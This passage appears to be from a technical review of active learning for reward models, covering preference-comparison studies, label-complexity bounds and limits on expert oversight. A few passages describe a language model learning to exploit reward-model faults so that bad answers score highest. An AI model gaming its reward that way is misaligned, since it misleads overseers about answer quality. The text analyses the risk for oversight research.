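Pretraining makes the cold start easier because it places similar items close together, so a learner can cover the main groups in the pool with its first few labels. Pretraining also helps random labelling, which is one reason the gap between active learning and random labelling stays small in the comparisons by Werner and colleagues.

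### Rare classes

Selection tends to save the most labels when one class is much rarer than the others, because random labelling then uses nearly all its labels on the common classes. Suppose 1% of a pool of 100,000 photographs show a rare defect. A random sample of 1,000 contains about ten examples of the defect. If a network trained on that sample can select another 1,000 photographs of which 20% show the defect, labelling them adds 200 examples. Random labelling would need about 20,000 labels to find as many.

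When two classes are equally common, about half of a random sample belongs to each, so selecting which items to label can at most double the number of examples from one class. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, selection can multiply that number by up to 100.

The cold start is also worse for rare classes. As in the fraud problem, the network has nothing to guide its selection until it gets a first example, unless pretraining or an expert's search provides a starting point.

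Overall accuracy hides nearly all the benefit of finding more examples of the defect, because a network that never reports the defect is already 99% accurate. The benefit is visible in a measure that gives each class equal weight.

The data sets used by Werner and colleagues all have equally common classes, with 6,000, 600 and about 10,000 photographs per class. Selection helps more when classes are imbalanced, so the gains of 1–4% may understate what it saves when one class is rare.

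### Comparisons for reward models

Developers train reward models for language models mostly on comparison queries. A person says which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and the reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. The usual model of these choices, Bradley–Terry, applies the logistic regression of the previous section to the difference between the two scores, so a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

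Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, note that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take more than four years of full-time work. They tested whether selection could reduce the number of comparisons needed, using human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Their reward model had 417 million parameters, and each method could reveal 4,096 labels from a training set of 92,858. At each step, the method drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one that seemed most informative.

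Gleave and Irving tried three rules for choosing which comparisons to label, and none significantly beat random labelling over five runs. The first was uncertainty sampling. The other two used an ensemble of reward models trained from the same pretrained network, with different random starting points for the last layer and different random weights on the data. One rule chose the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most. The other, Thompson sampling, picked one member at random and chose the comparison with the highest score from that member.

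To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and used it to generate labels in place of people, so that they knew the true probability of each label. They then checked whether the ensemble disagreed most where its error was largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. They suspect that models trained from one pretrained network are too similar for their disagreement to show where they are wrong. Another problem was that people disagree on many of the comparisons that uncertainty sampling favoured.

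Gleave and Irving point out that the experiment may underestimate the benefit of selection because selection was limited to existing pairs of summaries. Newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

### Human labels and optimal design

Zhao and Jun also used recorded human labels, from a public data set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their rule chooses which pairs of answers to label based on the confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. Suppose the estimated difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. Rules that only reduce uncertainty would select the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval lies entirely above zero, so it already shows which answer is better. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second pair, whose interval would have to narrow to less than ± 0.1 to exclude zero.

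Over 50 runs, this rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately on average than random labelling, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other selection methods. Zhao and Jun report accuracy at equal budgets instead of the number of labels saved at equal accuracy.

They also tested the reward models on 1,000 new prompts. For each prompt, a language model wrote eight answers, the reward model picked one, and two larger reward models judged the choice. On average, the new rule beat all five alternatives at each of three budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage varied across the alternatives and was fairly small over D-optimal design.

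Zhao and Jun kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it. Most developers train the whole network, and design rules for whole networks rely on a rougher approximation. *ActiveDPO* (2025), for instance, estimates the uncertainty of a comparison from how the scores of the two answers would change if the network's parameters moved slightly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of preference learning, cautions that nobody has fully studied how accurate such local approximations are for deep networks.

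### Simulated labels and tenfold savings

The largest recent savings come from experiments in which a model replaces the expert. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters. The choices between its responses came from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from human feedback.

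For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicts the outcome of each comparison, and the learner selects the pair on which the predictions vary most for labeling. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied least on a pair of answers that both meant "positive" in different words, and most on a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "neutral".

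With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method did as well as a standard method with 200,000, a saving of over 90%. The gain held on 1,000 held-out prompts, but these came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the simulator that supplied the labels also judged the answers.

Selection accounts for only part of the saving. The standard method only compares answers from the original language model, whereas the new one updates the model after every 64 prompts, so later comparisons involve better answers. Asghari and colleagues found that a version with the same updates but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the standard method. Choosing pairs by disagreement improved the results further, but they report this gain only as win-rate curves and don't give the number of labels it saves on its own.

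They also project that one million labels would match a billion under the standard method. Their experiments used 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the standard method's curve about 5,000 times beyond the data. They put the gains in earlier work on selecting comparisons at two- to fivefold.

### Selecting for quality gaps

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of answers for the same prompts. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote an answer, and a large language model judge rated answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They used the resulting comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

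Suppose the learner's plausible score ranges for four answers to a prompt are 2.0 to 2.4 for A, 1.0 to 3.0 for B, 0.9 to 3.1 for C and −1.0 to 0.0 for D.

- A rule called InfoMax asks about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, B and C.
- DeltaUCB asks about the pair with the largest possible gap, C and D.

A third rule, DRTS, also selects for large gaps, but it draws plausible scores at random. The table gives the improvement over the untrained starting model for seven of the nine methods. The starting model averaged 0.506 on four tests of the fine-tuned language model, and the starting score for the reward model was 0.290.

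| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that both look best (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Large gap, random draws (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
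| Always the same small and large model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random for DPO and no better than random for the reward model. They attribute the success of the gap rules to clearer training signals, since a comparison between two similar answers is noisy.

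For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for large gaps gave better results than 60,000 random pairs, with 83–92% fewer labels. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full data set, a saving of only about a third.

The method in the last row of the table requires no labels. It assumes that the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. It gave the best DPO result but a poor reward model, probably because all the comparisons were between the same two models. The DPO result also suggests that much of the label savings in DPO comes from pairing answers of very different quality, which has little to do with resolving uncertainty.

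The results held on three further collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts. The gap rules gave significantly better language models than the comparisons published with each collection. For reward models, the published comparisons were better on the two collections that included data curated for that purpose. The gap rules were also among the best methods when two alternatives replaced DPO, although random pairs did much better with those alternatives when there were enough pairs.

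### Why the measured savings differ

The table sets out the four studies of comparisons side by side.

| Study | Source of labels | Baseline | Labels saved | Test on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | people, recorded earlier | random pairs | no significant gain | held-out comparisons |
| Zhao and Jun | people, recorded earlier | random pairs and four selection rules | higher accuracy at equal budgets | 1,000 new prompts |
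| Asghari and colleagues | simulated | standard method with random pairs | over 90%, not all from selection | 1,000 new prompts |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DPO | language-model judge | random pairs | 83–92% | standard tests and three other prompt collections |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | language-model judge | full data set without selection | about a third | standard test and three other prompt collections |

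The savings of 83% or more all come from artificial judges. The simulator used by Asghari and colleagues draws its choices from the same Bradley–Terry model that the learner assumes, so its mistakes follow a pattern the learner expects, while human mistakes may not. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers blamed labellers under time pressure, who used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Selection cannot remove this kind of error, because the labels are consistently wrong in the same direction. The two studies with human labels did not ask people to judge newly chosen pairs, so they did not measure how people respond to the pairs a selection rule picks.

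The pool of candidate comparisons also matters. Gleave and Irving's learner chose from 16 existing comparisons at a time, while 30 answers to one prompt give 435 possible pairs of widely varying quality. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a two-stage selection rule in online DPO, where the answers come from the model being trained, and found random pairs hard to beat at equal budgets. It suggests that such answers may already be so varied and relevant that selection has little to add.

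Some reported gains reduce training data but not labelling. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects subsets of already labelled preference data by the gap between the scores of the two answers in each comparison. Training on these subsets beat training on the full data set in 88% of cases. This shows that some labelled comparisons do harm or add nothing, but not whether the useful ones could have been identified before labelling.

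Selection also shifts some of the work from judging answers to generating them. Melikidze and colleagues generated 1.8 million answers by running 30 models on 60,000 prompts, and judged all of them in advance to compare the methods. A user who applies one method would need far fewer judgements but would still have to generate the candidates. That is worthwhile if a doctor or lawyer does the judging, but may not be if the judge is another language model.

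## Whether the bounds limit expert oversight of reward models

The label complexity bounds assume that the learner picks from a fixed class of modest VC dimension, that the pool comes from the same distribution as the items the classifier will later face, that success means few wrong labels, and that the learner can request a label for any item. A reward model trained on expert judgments meets each of these assumptions only in part.

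### The size of the class

*Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) cites a result for networks whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension d of such a network is at least proportional to the number of parameters times the number of layers. The reward model that Gleave and Irving tested had 417 million parameters. Its architecture is different, so the result is only a rough guide, but with d = 417 million the passive baseline d/ε is about 42 billion labels at ε = 0.01. The experiments in the previous section produced useful reward models with tens of thousands of labels, so this baseline is not useful for planning a labelling budget.

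The premise fits better if the developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear layer on its output, as Zhao and Jun did. Suppose the network turns each answer into a list x of 4,096 numbers, and w is the layer's weights. The model prefers answer a to answer b if w·(x_a − x_b) is positive. This rule is a halfspace through the origin with d = 4,096. If the differences are well spread, random labelling takes about 410,000 comparisons to reach ε = 0.01 and the band method takes about 27,000, ignoring constants.

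Verdicts on single answers are harder to learn than comparisons. A rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable answers needs a cut-off, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. If 1% of answers are unacceptable and the data are Gaussian, the lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues implies that a learner limited to the pool needs at least about 410,000 labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, just to halve the error rate of a model that accepts everything.

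### Where the answers come from

Developers use a reward model to train a language model, and the training changes which answers the language model gives. Suppose the reward model scores one odd kind of answer far too highly, and that kind makes up 0.1% of the pool. The mistake adds 0.1 percentage points to the reward model's error rate on the pool, well within an error tolerance of ε = 0.01. If the language model then learns to give such answers 20% of the time, the reward model is wrong on at least 20% of the answers it scores.

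If a shift in the answers makes no kind of answer more than C times as common, an error rate of ε on the pool becomes at most Cε. To guarantee an error rate of at most 0.01 after the shift when C = 200, the learner has to reach 0.00005 on the pool. Binary search with a perfect expert needs about twice as many labels to reach 0.00005 as to reach 0.01. A learner whose class doesn't fit the expert's standard needs 200² = 40,000 times as many, because the number of labels it needs grows with 1/ε².

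Wang and Dughmi point out that even a learner that constructs its own items needs samples from the distribution, because without them all the probability might lie on points it never asked about. The practical remedy is to refresh the pool as the language model changes, as Asghari and colleagues did.

### What counts as a mistake

The bounds count every wrong comparison equally, so they don't distinguish between two reward models with the same error rate when only one is safe to use. For example, both might get 5% of comparisons wrong, but the safe one errs only on pairs that are nearly tied, while the other errs whenever one of the two answers contains dangerous medical advice.

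If a reward model is used only to pick the best of eight answers, only seven of the 28 pairwise comparisons matter, the ones that include the best answer. The model can get the other 21 wrong and still pick correctly. The bounds may therefore overstate the number of labels needed to pick a good answer, and they may understate the number needed to avoid a rare disaster. When scores are used directly in training, their size matters as well as their order, which makes the problem closer to the logistic regression of Zhou and colleagues than to classification.

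### Which questions the learner can ask

A developer can ask a language model to write new answers, and experts can compare them or search for failures. Pool-based theory doesn't allow this, so its lower bounds don't strictly apply. But some classes stay hard to learn whatever items the learner constructs, as Wang and Dughmi show for intervals.

In another respect the developer has less freedom, because experts work in parallel and the learner usually has to choose a whole batch of questions before it sees any answers. In the threshold example, the learner found the cut-off among 3,001 places with 12 labels by asking one question at a time. With batches of 50, the first batch leaves up to 59 possible places and the second up to two, so the learner needs one more label, for a total of 101. That is about 30 times fewer than 3,000, compared with 250 times fewer when asking one question at a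 time.

### Is the worst case realistic?

The argument that the bounds limit expert oversight starts from the fact that a lower bound holds for every algorithm, so no way of training a neural network can avoid it on the problems it describes. Large networks can also represent those problems. Three hidden units are enough to produce a narrow bump along one measurement, and applying a cut-off to that bump labels a short interval 1 and everything else 0. A class of large networks therefore includes the interval classifiers, and so the fraud problem.

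The usual reply is that these bounds describe worst cases. An expert's standard is unlikely to consist of one isolated exception, and pretrained features place similar answers close together, so a label on one answer gives information about many others. Cui and Lu (2026) similarly object in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* that most worst-case bounds become uninformative as the data's dimension grows.

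The reply is convincing for photographs, which don't change in response to the classifier. It is weaker for reward models, because a language model trained for high scores moves towards the answers that the reward model gets wrong. Training can therefore produce a distribution close to the worst case even if the original pool was harmless.

Pretrained features can also reduce what selection saves. Freezing the network shrinks d, but it can only raise ν, the error of the best available classifier, because fewer classifiers remain. Suppose freezing halves d and doubles ν. The passive count dν/ε² stays the same, while the active count dν²/ε² doubles. If d shrinks more, both counts can fall, but selection still saves a smaller share of the labels because ν is higher.

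At ε = 0.01, about 300 random labels are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a single exception that affects 1% of answers. The larger label requirement comes from the term that grows with ν²/ε², which depends on why the expert and the best model disagree.

### Random mistakes and a model that cannot fit

Suppose the best reward model in the class contradicts 10% of the expert's labels. The expert may mislabel 10% of items at random while the class contains her true standard, or she may make no mistakes but have a standard that no model in the class can represent. The number of labels needed differs about tenfold between these two cases.

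The table gives the counts per unit of d for a linear reward model at ε = 0.01, omitting constants and all logarithms except log₂(1/ε). The first savings column is the ratio of the two counts, and the last column gives the saving at ε = 0.001. In the misfit rows, the active count is the minimum that any learner needs in the worst case.

| Premise | Passive labels | Active labels | Largest saving, ε = 0.01 | Largest saving, ε = 0.001 |
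|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert, class fits, well-spread items | 100 | 7 | 15 times | 100 times |
| Perfect expert, class fits, hardest distribution | 100 | 100 | none | none |
| Random slips on 10% of items, well-spread items | 125 | 10 | 12 times | 80 times |
| Random slips on 30% of items, well-spread items | 250 | 42 | 6 times | 40 times |
| Expert unsure only near the boundary (α = ½) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times | 32 times |
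| Class cannot fit, ν = 0.1 | 1,100 | 100 | 11 times | 10 times |
| Class cannot fit, ν = 0.3 | 3,100 | 900 | 3 times | 3 times |

At 10% disagreement and ε = 0.01, the savings are almost the same in the two cases. The misfit requires about ten times as many labels whichever method the developer uses, and its saving stops growing at about a factor of 1/ν. The agnostic lower bound sets this limit, and Hanneke has shown that the leading term of the best active label count matches that bound for every class.

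The passive column for the misfit rows now has firm support. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner that matches the passive lower bound, up to a constant, at every fixed value of ν. The best bound on labels for the standard method, which picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes, is larger by a factor of about log(1/ν), or 2.3 at ν = 0.1.

A developer can tell an expert's slips from a model class that can't fit her labels by having her label some items twice. If she slips independently on 10% of items each time, her second label will contradict her first on about 18 of 100 repeated items. If she is consistent and the class can't fit her labels, none will change. The test works only if she has forgotten her first answers. Using a second expert instead would mix slips with differences in standards.

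If experts are consistent, the ceiling may not hold. To choose between two marking rubrics that differ on 500 essays, an active learner can ask about all 500, whatever ε is. At the passive rate of Ben-David and colleagues, random labelling takes about 7,900 labels at ε = 0.001. They leave active learning of larger classes to future work. Asking about every disagreement is also of little use for open-ended text, where two standards can differ on an unlimited number of answers.

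### Training a model and certifying it

Certifying a reward model requires an expert to label a random sample of items, and active selection does little to reduce the number of labels needed. If the model and the expert disagree on about 10% of items, estimating that rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 3,500 labels.

The audit takes about 3,500 labels, whatever the dimension d. For a linear layer on 4,096 features and a class that can't fit the labels perfectly, active training takes about 410,000 labels, so the audit adds less than 1%. With only ten features, active training takes about 1,000 labels and passive training 11,000. Including the audit, the totals are 4,500 and 14,500, so passive training needs about three times as many labels as active training, instead of 11 times.

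The audited answers have to come from the language model that the developer will deploy. If further training changes its answers, the audit no longer covers them.

### Finding one acceptable answer

Sometimes a user needs only one answer that an expert accepts, not an accurate reward model. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) study this problem in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*. A language model generates candidates, a reward model scores them using few resources, and a verifier, which could be an expert, gives the final yes or no using far more. The search ends when the verifier accepts a candidate.

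Suppose generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of work and verifying it takes 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score, and half of these pass verification, compared with 2% of the others. If the user verifies every candidate, each one takes 11 units and passes with probability 0.068, so finding one that passes takes about 160 units on average. If the user verifies only the high scorers, each candidate generated takes 2 units on average and yields a pass with probability 0.05, so finding one that passes takes an average of 40 units, with 20 candidates generated and two verified.

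Dughmi and colleagues prove that if the pass probabilities are known, the best policy always has this form. It verifies a candidate if its chance of passing exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

c_ver · E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ · c_rew,

where R is a random candidate's score, h(R) its chance of passing, c_ver the cost of verification and c_rew the cost of generating and scoring. The total cost is then c_ver/τ. In the example, τ is 0.25.

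In practice, the user doesn't know h. The paper's algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds, each costing roughly twice as much as the last. In each round, it adds new candidates to those it hasn't yet verified, ranks them all by score and verifies the top ones. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP costs at most 154 times as much as the best policy, however hard the prompt is. That constant is large, but it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy or number of parameters.

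Finding an acceptable answer can take far fewer reviews than learning the expert's standard. Suppose an expert accepts all of 1,000 answers except possibly one. Learning exactly which answers she accepts is the fraud problem and takes nearly 1,000 reviews, but finding an acceptable one takes at most two. Dughmi and colleagues capture this difference with the centered star number, which is defined like the star number except that the central classifier must reject everything. In this example the centered star number is 2, while the ordinary star number is 1,000.

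Without any assumption linking scores to acceptance, search can also be hard. If exactly one of many kinds of answer is acceptable and the scores don't show which, a user who doesn't know the right kind must verify many unacceptable answers. In the worst case, the ratio of this user's cost to that of a user who knows the right kind is proportional to the smaller of the centered star number and c_ver/c_rew.

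In experiments with a cost ratio of 10, ADAP solved all 27 competition mathematics problems and all 83 programming problems. The lowest-cost fixed plan with the same success rate, which generated and verified the same numbers of candidates for every problem, cost 2.9 times as much on mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. But ADAP verified about 155 candidates per mathematics problem and 61 per programming problem. A computer can check that many by comparing final answers or running tests, as it did here, but having an expert read each one would be too expensive. The experiments also left out problems for which the generator produced no correct answer, including 33 of the 60 mathematics problems, because the search would never have ended on them.

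The assumption about scores is the weak point for oversight. If the language model has learned to exploit a fault in the reward model, the worst answers may get the highest scores, and ADAP would send them to the expert first.

### Label bounds for neural networks

Zhu and Nowak replace the fixed class with networks that grow as the target error shrinks. They assume that η(x), the probability that the label is 1, changes smoothly across m measurements, with smoothness q as in the regression results. The learner first chooses a network size just large enough to approximate η to the required precision, which limits the VC dimension. It then requests labels only where the remaining networks disagree.

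Under Tsybakov noise with exponent α, and if the disagreement coefficient stays small, the counts grow as

- 1/ε^((1−α)(2+m/q)) for active learning,
- 1/ε^((1−α)(2+m/q)+α) for passive learning.

Passive learning needs 1/ε^α times as many labels as active learning, the same ratio as for thresholds. For α = ½ and ε = 0.01, the ratio is ten, whatever the number of measurements. With two measurements and q = 1, active learning needs 10,000 labels and passive learning needs 100,000. With ten measurements, they need 10¹² and 10¹³, which are both too many to collect. The guarantee is relevant to language only if pretrained features leave very few measurements that matter.

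Zhu and Nowak note that no active learner beats the passive rate in this setting if nothing limits the share of close calls (α = 0). This is compatible with Hanneke's result that active learning always helps, because his gain is a factor proportional to ν. When the expert's labels are close to coin flips, ν is near one half, so the gain is only a constant factor.

If the network is allowed to abstain, the number of labels needed falls to a power of log(1/ε) without any condition on the noise, as it does for simpler classes. But the expert then has to decide the cases where the network abstains herself.

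### Splitting a budget between two batches

Cui and Lu calculate the error itself instead of its rate of growth. They study a linear classifier trained on about as many labels as it has features, as it would be for a developer with 4,096 features and a few thousand expert comparisons. The items are Gaussian and the labels have no noise. The learner labels a random first batch, trains a classifier on it, uses the remaining labels on the items closest to that classifier's boundary, and trains a final classifier on both batches. As the pool and the number of features grow in proportion, the final error approaches a value they can compute by solving a system of equations.

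For a fixed total budget, the best first batch is intermediate in size. A very small one produces a poor classifier that selects poor items, and a very large one leaves too few labels for selection. Between these extremes, the error can also rise to a peak and fall again. With 2,000 features and a pool of 16,000 items, the error peaks when the first batch has about 2,000 items, because the first classifier overfits and its selections are biased. The final classifier has the same number of features and labels throughout, so the peak comes only from the mix of labeled items. Cui and Lu also found a best split between the batches when training classifiers to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

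Earlier analyses didn't count the labels used to train the first classifier toward the budget, and some found that with small budgets it is better to label items far from the boundary. When Cui and Lu counted those labels, this policy did consistently worse than labelling items near the boundary in the small-budget setting they tested. A classifier trained on few labels points in the wrong direction, and labelling distant items reinforces its mistake. The large-gap rules of Melikidze and colleagues did well on preference data, where close comparisons are noisy. Cui and Lu's labels are exact, so their result doesn't settle which policy suits human comparisons.

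### Limits for a particular training method

Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression*, derive lower bounds that don't use the size of the class. They treat the labelled set as a compressed description of the task and the training algorithm as the decoder that reconstructs a classifier from it. The learner sees the task only through a finite pool, which acts as a noisy channel. Roughly, if the decoder needs R bits to reach the target error and each labelled example takes b bits to encode, the learner needs at least R/b examples.

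The bound applies to a single training algorithm, assuming the best possible selection of examples to label for that algorithm. It includes one term for how much the algorithm overfits and another for the mismatch between its inductive bias and the task. This makes it suitable for large networks, which generalise far better than their VC dimension suggests. However, it is only a lower bound and provides no method for reaching it.

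### One budget for several domains

A reward model often has to satisfy experts in several domains, such as law, medicine and programming. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) studies a learner that must keep its worst error across k domains within ε of the lowest possible. Training on a separate sample for each domain takes about kd(ν + ε)/ε² labels. Passive learners can reduce this to (k + d)(ν + ε)/ε² because a classifier that does well on a mixture of domains also does well on a fixed share of them, so the learner can drop those and train on the rest.

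Zhang and Zhou's active learner repeats such a passive procedure on a shrinking region of disagreement. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs about

θ(d + k)·ν²/ε² + kν/ε²

labels once ε is small compared with ν, where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient of any domain. The last term doesn't shrink with selection. In a single domain, the learner can ignore items on which all candidates agree. With several domains it has to compare one candidate's error in law with another's in medicine, and the errors on those items no longer cancel. Measuring a domain's error rate to within ε takes about ν/ε² labels, as in an audit.

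The table shows the effect for d = 100, ν = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and θ = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Domains k | Passive labels | Active labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 10 times |
| 20 | 132,000 | 32,000 | 4 times |
| 100 | 220,000 | 120,000 | 1.8 times |

Zhang and Zhou prove that the term kν/ε² is unavoidable for learners that must return a single member of the class. Their lower bound doesn't cover learners that can return something else, such as a separate rule for each domain.

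The same calculation applies to a reward model that must stay accurate as the language model changes, if each version of the language model counts as a domain. A developer who wants one reward model to stay accurate across 100 versions would save less than half the labels by choosing which examples to label.
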